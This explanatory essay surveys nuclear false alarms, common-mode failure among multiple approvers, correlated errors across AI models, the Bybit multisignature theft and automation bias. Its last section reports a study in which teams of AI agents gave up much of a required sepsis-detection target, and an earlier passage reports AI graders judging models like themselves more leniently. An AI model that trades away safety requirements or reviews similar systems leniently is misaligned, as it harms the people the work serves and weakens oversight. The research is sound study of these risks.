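According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow passed into the live display. The Archive calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had not reproduced the failure, and he could not say whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

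Accounts also differ on how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to the records, but he was defending the system he ran.

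The details of a famous telephone call are just as uncertain. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call President Carter to report 2,200 Soviet missiles when Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. Odom's declassified notes have since raised doubts about whether the call happened as described.

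The cause of the June 1980 alarm is much clearer. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip costing less than 50 cents failed and changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own screens did not show what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error.

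*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of June 3 from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down.

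Then Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference anyway. This automatically triggered other measures, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The last alert ended at 2:58, after 33 minutes.

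According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had recognized the error within minutes. They saw that the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern they would expect from an attack, and different command posts had different numbers. The senators thought the duty officer called the larger conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He sees no good reason why the officers did not end the incident much earlier, and suspects they continued because they were following their checklists.

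Events three days later support him. NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Strategic Air Command again ordered crews to start their engines, although it knew the system had been producing false warnings. The Pentagon's conference ended after four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

NORAD then removed missile numbers from the line-check message and added a display of what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

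### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). The satellite, clouds and sun had lined up in a way that defeated the designers' precautions against glare.

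Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. He knew the system had flaws and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Independent evidence came later, when ground radars, which could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He waited about 23 minutes before the absence of any explosions settled the matter, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022).

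Petrov's reasoning led him to the right conclusion because the false attack was small. In 1979, the same reasoning would have suggested that the false attack was real, because the display showed the kind of massive attack that officers had trained for.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though popular accounts often claim he did. His post could not order a launch, several higher command centers would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time called for launching only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But he could not be sure what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite at a second viewing angle the next year, so that a reflection could not blind both satellites at once.

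On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its speed, altitude and discarded stages made it look like a Trident missile from an American submarine. It was heading away from Russia, but its course could have suited a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm.

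Forden and colleagues conclude that Russia's satellites almost certainly showed no launches from the American missile fields, which made a large attack unlikely. But the satellites could not rule out missiles from submarines, and the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow in less time. By 2000 most of the satellites had failed or worn out, and the system could watch the American fields for at most 17 hours a day.

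There is no evidence that anyone ordered a launch during any of these alarms, although a disputed story from Okinawa would be an exception. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the account of John Bordne, a former airman, who said that crews on the island received a correctly coded order to fire nuclear cruise missiles during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. By his account, Captain William Bassett was suspicious because the alert level was too low and some of the targets were not in the Soviet Union, so he delayed until a superior canceled the order. Other veterans of the missile unit deny this, and no published official record confirms it. If Bordne is right, message authentication failed and one officer's doubts prevented a launch. The evidence is too weak to count the story for or against the safeguards.

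### Can more safeguards make weapons less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied many of these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued there and in later work that adding backups, guards and checks can make a dangerous system less safe.

One reason is that a backup may have a hidden link to the thing it backs up, or may introduce a new fault. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Similarly, NORAD's line-check message was meant to make warnings more reliable but produced false ones. In November 1979 several command posts showed the same warning because all their displays came from NORAD's computers. Their agreement made a local fault seem unlikely, although it was no stronger evidence than a single screen.

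People may also do less when they know someone else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Minot fits this well, because skipping an inspection mattered less to each person when there were supposed to be other inspections.

His remaining concern is that adding a safeguard may make an organization overconfident enough to take a new risk, as the Air Force did when it installed better locks and let launch officers sleep. Those changes may still have improved safety overall, because the officers had been sleeping anyway and the old lock barely protected anything.

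Adding guards also adds people who might be disloyal. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a team of ten has about a one in 100 chance of including one. The extra nine guards make a weapon safer only if the loyal ones would stop a traitor.

Sagan also argued that by blaming the false alarms on a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, officials avoided asking why the system let such small faults spread so far. He thought the same errors could have had much worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles had caused a threat assessment conference. If the launch and the chip failure had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles while NORAD's display showed hundreds of false ones.

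Brown drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the 1979 alarm. He told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade, because separate warning paths gave officers the evidence to overrule the computer. Hart and Goldwater also wrote that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines was a reversible precaution, and an attack would have required many more decisions. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses Hart and Goldwater's findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. Some Russian experts have similarly argued that the 1995 incident proved their own system worked.

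This reply is strongest for the American alarms, because the independent sensors were there by design and exposed the errors within minutes. It is weaker for 1983, when Petrov had to decide before the other evidence arrived. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers might fail to recognize a real attack if an enemy first fed false data into the system. Training officers to distrust the screens would help with false alarms but could make that problem worse.

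### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

The lack of a catastrophe so far does little to settle the argument. If the chance of an unauthorized detonation or a nuclear war by mistake were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without either would be about 45 percent (0.99^80). At 0.1 percent a year it would be about 92 percent, and at 3 percent about 9 percent. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against an annual risk of 3 percent or more. But someone who began by thinking 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now favor the lower figure by only about two to one.

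Risks also vary from year to year, so a quiet year is little evidence of how officers would treat an alarm during a crisis. Governments also keep many failures secret. The fault that caused the June false alarms had already caused one on May 28, 1980, which the public did not learn about for more than thirty years. And only survivors can compile such a record, which makes a clean one less surprising.

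Near misses are more informative than the clean record because they show which safeguards failed and what stopped the error. But no confirmed case shows what crews would do with a genuine launch order based on a false warning. During missile training in 1973, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and no confirmed case answers that question either.

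The false alarms also happened in systems that let officers check a processed display against more direct sensor data. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a few odd numbers. The officers at Strategic Air Command could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

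## What does a second approver add when both rely on the same AI product?

A second approver, who must agree before an act can go ahead, helps only if they might notice an error that the first approver missed. During the false alarm of June 1980, screens at different command posts showed different numbers, which helped officers see that something was wrong. Officers would lose that clue if they all received the same AI product in the same form.

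Suppose two officers must both approve a strike on a mobile missile launcher, and both read the same AI-generated report that the launcher is parked under some trees. The object is actually an inflatable decoy. Each officer can check that the order is genuine and that the other follows the procedure, but neither check would reveal the decoy. Requiring a second approval still helps, because one of the officers may be more skeptical or happen to know the area. It helps less when more of their errors have a common source.

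### Independent and shared errors

If each approver accepts a false picture of the situation 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both accept the same false picture 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The second approver catches nine out of ten errors that get past the first. With a third approver, all three would accept the same false picture 0.1 percent of the time.

As with a warhead's two strong links, this multiplication gives the wrong answer when a common-mode failure is possible. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β that comes from causes affecting all components at once, and a remainder that is independent. If one approver is wrong with probability p, the chance that all n approvers are wrong together is approximately

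βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each approver errs 10 percent of the time (p) and half of those errors come from shared faults (β), then shared faults mislead every approver 5 percent of the time. Each approver also has a 5 percent chance of making a separate error, and two approvers both do so 0.25 percent of the time. Both are therefore wrong 5.25 percent of the time, more than five times the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. A third approver lowers the rate only to 5.01 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent.

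| Share of errors from a common source (β) | One approver wrong | Two wrong together | Three wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.06% | 2.54% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.01% | 9.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

For an armed force with two approvers who share half of their errors (β = 0.5), halving that share would therefore cut the chance that both err from 5.25 to 3.06 percent, far more than adding a third approver would.

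The model makes some strong assumptions. One is that a shared fault misleads every approver, although in practice a suspicious one might see through it. Another is that all other errors are independent, which would be untrue if a junior officer tended to defer to a senior one. The model also assumes that every approver is equally fallible and that all of them must agree. The most doubtful assumption in war is that p and β are fixed. An enemy who knows that both approvers use one source will try to corrupt it, so β could be close to 1 for a crucial order even if peacetime exercises suggested a lower value.

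Independence also worsens the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because more well-founded orders are blocked. If each approver wrongly rejects 10 percent of true pictures, two independent approvers will block 19 percent of well-founded orders, compared with 10 percent for two who share all their errors. A commander who worries mainly about delay may therefore prefer that everyone see the same picture, unless the rules let some approvers outvote the rest.

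### Where approvers share information

Information passes through several stages before an approver acts on it, and two approvers may share any of them.

| Level | Example of a shared fault | What would restore independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A satellite mistakes reflected sunlight for a launch, or a camera photographs a decoy | A sensor that works on a different physical principle or from a different position |
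| Database | An old entry lists a civilian building as a barracks | Records that different people compiled from different sources, with the origin of each entry |
| Model | An AI system misclassifies a truck as a launcher | Human analysis of the original data, or a model with different training data and a different design |
| Summary | An AI-written briefing turns "possibly" into "probably" | A second summary by someone who has not seen the first, or access to the underlying reports |
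| Screen | Software displays something other than what the approver is about to authorize | A separate device that gets its data by a separate route |

Giving two approvers separate tools at one stage exposes only the faults that arise at that stage or later. If two officers use different models to analyze the same photograph, they may catch one model's mistake, but if the photograph shows a decoy, both models will analyze the decoy. Likewise, in November 1979, separate screens all displayed the same false attack, and only direct sensor readings exposed it.

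Checking sensor readings takes skill and time. An officer who can read a briefing may not be able to interpret a radar trace, and a president with less than ten minutes to decide could hardly begin to examine the raw data.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts about how AI and other new technologies might affect nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that several feared an attack on the information the president relies on, which could lead to "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy might plant false data, fake the voices of trusted advisers or blind selected sensors, either to provoke a mistaken launch or to make the president doubt a real warning.

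One interviewee worried that a detailed, polished briefing written by a language model might lead the president to believe that subordinates had already applied a good deal of judgment to its contents. Several people would then appear to have reviewed the information when perhaps none of them had.

Two approvers can depend on the same AI at every stage. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a warning chain in which AI does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader still decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader has no other information to base the decision on. A second leader with a veto would also have only what the AI provided.

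Lin also thinks an AI system responsible for combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because the test data imitated one. That seems to depend on whether the system would also have received the direct sensor readings, which contradicted the test data.

### Separate work can fail together

Giving approvers separate sources does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. The classic evidence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using whichever output most versions produced, so that a mistake in any one version would be overruled. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

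Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million cases.

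Most of the programs, 23 in all, gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment.

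About half the faults involved more than one program. To determine whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or group of friends could not alone explain them. One explanation they offered was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes in the same places.

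Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that voting may be less reliable than multiplying the separate failure rates suggests, not that it was useless. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other work. Still, the reason for the shared faults seems general. For example, two intelligence analysts in separate rooms may both mistake a decoy for a launcher because the decoy is convincing.

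Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to coding agents running 23 different models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

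Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority result. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times, because the other members outvoted errors that only one program made. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, at an average of about 416 times each. We would expect so many groups to fail at almost the same rate if two members of each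 had made the same mistake, which voting could not correct. This pattern closely resembles the beta-factor model.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Approvers could get a second opinion from another company's language model, but the two models may make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60 percent of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

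Chance is a rather low standard for comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people would presumably also agree on them more often than chance predicts. More troubling, accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection.

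Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the applicants without interviews were no doubt poor candidates, so the 20 percent figure doesn't measure shared error alone, but applying to 20 firms still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

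Two good models also agree often simply because both are right, which makes it harder to measure how far they share mistakes. If two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time, they will both be right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent, so their results will match in 82 percent. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed matches − expected matches) ÷ (1 − expected matches)

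Models that fail independently score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. The two approvers in the earlier example, who share half their errors, would match in 90.5 percent of cases and score about 0.47.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that mistakes were more alike among more capable models.

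The same researchers studied models that grade other models' answers without an answer key, and found that graders favored models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher (51 percent against 41) on a version of the test with known answers. A second AI system that reviews an intelligence report may therefore be most lenient toward the mistakes it would have made itself.

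None of these numbers is a value of β for military approvers. The 60 percent figure, for instance, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Exam questions also have little in common with blurred images of vehicles, and the models in both leaderboard studies are now old. Ron and colleagues used newer models and still found shared faults, though more than half of their 48 programs never failed.

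Some military writers call the general worry "algorithmic monoculture". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared AI designs reduce the variety of thinking commanders need to recognize deception and surprise.

### The Bybit theft

One theft shows how a single fault can defeat several approvers, though AI played no known part in it. On February 21, 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to sign off on what looked like a routine transfer between company accounts. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, the chief financial officer called him to say the money was gone.

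The signers all used a web application from a company called Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened:

1. The hackers took over a Safe developer's computer and planted malicious code in the application.
2. The code let the application work normally until one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted account.
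3. It then saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one for signature.
4. After the signer approved, it put the original details back, so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer.
5. Once they had three signatures, the hackers submitted the substituted transaction. It replaced the program that controlled the account with one of their own, and they emptied the account.

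Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the hackers first tricked the developer, then stole temporary access keys that let them bypass the extra login checks on Safe's cloud account.

The approval system worked as designed, in that three authorized people each gave a valid signature. Requiring five signatures would not have helped if all five signers had used the same application.

Zhou did have another source of information, because he signed with a hardware device that had its own screen. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said on a livestream two hours later that all the signers had seen the same altered display, that the web address was Safe's real one, and that he had not checked the transaction on the device before signing.

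Checking might not have saved the money, because a separate display is of limited use to an approver who can't understand it. Rivas and colleagues compare how the real and false transactions would have looked on such a display, and much of the difference lies in long strings of letters and digits. The most important clue was an operation code of 1 instead of the usual 0, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same code a month earlier.

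Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler program for controlling such accounts, so that signers can read what they are approving. They also suggest an internal service that would compare each transaction with preset rules. Safe now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match the transaction's contents.

These remedies work because software can compare the transaction on the screen exactly with the one sent for signature. The same technique could protect a military approver from a screen that displays one target while the order names another. It would not help against the decoy under the trees, because the screen and the order would match.

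### Can AI add an independent check?

The beta-factor arithmetic also supports using AI. The two officers who share half their errors together accept 5.25 percent of false pictures. Adding an AI monitor that uses entirely separate data and misses 30 percent of false pictures would cut that to about 1.6 percent, if its errors are independent of theirs. Adding a third officer who reads the same report and is wrong only 10 percent of the time would cut it only to 5.01 percent. A mediocre check that has its own information can therefore be more useful than a better one that relies on the same report, provided that somebody acts on its objections. The monitor will also object to some true pictures, and so delay some justified orders.

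Many of the experts NTI interviewed thought AI could make warnings of nuclear attack more reliable, because it can combine data from more sensors and find patterns faster than people can. Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on whether an attack was under way. This could stop one model's invented or biased result from causing a false alarm. But the experiment with coding agents suggests that such a vote would mostly remove errors made by only one model and leave those the models share.

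Warning models would have one source of shared error that is hard to avoid. There has never been a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the models partly on synthetic data, meaning artificial records of imagined attacks. If several models learned from the same simulations, they could all misjudge a real event in the same way. One of the experts interviewed stressed the need for great care with such data. The interviews record informed opinions, not evidence of how well the systems would perform.

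Lin's case for AI in nuclear surety is more modest and perhaps stronger. Reliability programs continually evaluate people using a large amount of information about their conduct, finances and health, and AI could flag items of concern for a person to review. It could also help control access to weapons by recognizing people from patterns such as the way they walk. Here the AI would use evidence that a partner in a two-person team normally doesn't have.

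Lin considers AI less risky where people have time to review its output and can compare it with known facts. Personnel screening usually allows that time, while a warning of incoming missiles allows very little. Even in screening, the benefit could shrink if human evaluators came to rely on the AI and looked less carefully themselves, which would be another case of Sagan's social shirking.

Anyone buying an independent check would also need to know how it was built. Kim and colleagues found that when two Meta models, one based on a close relative of the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Two military products with different names and suppliers could share errors just as often if they were built on the same model.

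An armed force could test for this much as Knight and Leveson did. It could present its officers and the AI monitor with the same staged deceptions, count how often both failed, and compare that with how often both would fail if their errors were independent. But Knight and Leveson drew their test cases at random, whereas an enemy would look for a deception that the exercises had left out.

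## Do pairs of people catch more machine errors than one person?

In controlled experiments, pairs usually catch fewer machine errors than two independent checkers would, and in some experiments they do no better than one person alone. Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it does not flag. This bias leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other available information contradicts it. For example, an officer makes a commission error by approving a strike on a decoy because an AI system labeled it a launcher, without looking at a report that contradicts the label.

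### Crews and solo pilots

The closest tests of the two-person rule are simulated flights that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students at a desktop computer steered with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch any mistake by glancing at the instruments.

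In one experiment, 40 of 80 students used an automated aid. It stayed silent during six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. It still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, all using the aid. They told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring, and gave the copilot multiplication problems to simulate other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

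A person who follows an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions is misled about 54 percent of the time. If two such people checked independently and either could stop the mistake, they would follow about 1.8 of the six (0.54 × 0.54 × 6). The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one.

However, the copilot only assisted the pilot, who pressed all the buttons and did not need the copilot's agreement. Requiring both to agree might have prevented more commission errors, but it would have done little about omission errors, because the two would not seek approval to respond to an event that neither had noticed.

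In a NASA simulation, two-person crews of professional pilots still showed automation bias, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka also investigated why people followed wrong instructions. In a written scenario, a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Skitka told seventy students how reliable each source was and asked them which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they usually followed the more reliable source. This suggests that people in the simulator went wrong because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and trusted the computer more. If so, showing an approver the conflicting evidence may help more than adding a second approver who doesn't look for it either.

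### Social loafing

People sometimes do less because others share the task. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Sagan calls it social shirking. One explanation is that people work hard only if they expect their effort to affect a result they care about.

Domeinski and colleagues, researchers in Berlin, found in 2007 that people checked an automated system less often when they believed a partner was monitoring it too. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reported the same effect with 46 participants. In both studies, participants worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, where the system diagnosed conditions in a series of reaction chambers. They could click to see the raw data behind each diagnosis, but they also had two other tasks to do. In the 2013 study, those who thought they had a partner were also more likely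 to miss a surprise failure.

A pair could do better than one person if the partners checked different things. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this with 36 participants and 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs averaged 125 diagnoses fully checked by one or both partners, which was not significantly more than the average for people working alone.

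The pairs left an average of 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a person working alone, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Two people working independently, each checking as often as the solo participants, would have left about 7 unchecked. On these averages, the pairs lost roughly half of their possible gain to social loafing.

The pairs' advantage came mostly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more often, while those with partners checked slightly less. The session lasted only about 48 minutes, so the effect over a long shift is unclear.

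Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals. The other pairs therefore seem to have failed largely because of how the job was set up.

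In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies outside health care, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual searches. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Some of these studies are probably the experiments described above, so the review adds less evidence than nine new studies would.

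People may loaf more in larger groups. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but a large enough team does worse.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is the five-milligram dose", and the second nurse judges whether that seems right. An officer would prime a colleague in the same way by summarizing an AI report before the colleague had read it.

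Independent checks are rare in practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites a study of nearly 300 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The nurses double-checked more than 90 percent of doses but made only about 1 percent of the checks independently, even though the hospital's policy explained step by step how to do so. Among doses that required a double check, observers found 72 errors per 100 doses that got one and 71 per 100 that didn't.

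The same nurses sometimes double-checked medicines that did not require it, and those doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps a check works better when someone has a doubt, though nurses may also have chosen to check at calmer times.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, helps explain why nurses prime each other. The rules required two signatures, and primed checking was a quick way to get them. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole check for a familiar dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An officer who had approved hundreds of accurate target reports might feel the same about the next one.

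Simulations with planted errors give double-checking more support. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the second nurse helped more with a simple error, a wrong vial, than with an error in a weight-based dose. The harder dosing error is probably closer to the problem of a convincing decoy.

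A larger simulation, published in March 2026, tested properly independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Nurses caught 66 percent of planted errors when checking alone and 78 percent when checking in pairs. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs should have caught about 89 percent. Under the beta-factor model, pairs would catch about 78 percent if 60 percent of misses had a common cause, although loafing probably explains part of the shortfall.

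The benefit depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years of practice, detection rose from 63 to 83 percent. Among newer nurses it fell from 73 to 67 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. The newer nurses also found noticeably fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, which suggests they were relying on the second. Independent checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. That delay would be acceptable for a strike planned over several days, but not for a response to a missile warning.

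### Aircraft identification with AI advice

Experiments on national security tasks have mostly tested people one at a time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. This let the researchers measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

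In the survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. So a short introduction to AI could make some approvers trust it too much. However, the survey compared different people and did not track anyone through training.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine countries. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

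The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The Academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The public took part at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. The cadets' results are still the most encouraging evidence here about future officers, but they do not show whether two cadets would do better than one.

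In both surveys, participants gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. An officer who opens an AI-written report often sees the machine's conclusion first, so the surveys may understate automation bias in practice.

### When the approvers are AI agents

An approver could also be an AI system. AI agents don't get bored, but teams of them can show something similar to social loafing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight programmers), all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

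With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and only 1 to 5 points with the two weakest. On another task, writing a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore did not guarantee safe behavior on another.

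The researchers also tried requiring a reviewer to accept each piece of work before a programmer could finish it. In some versions, they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither arrangement reliably closed the gap.

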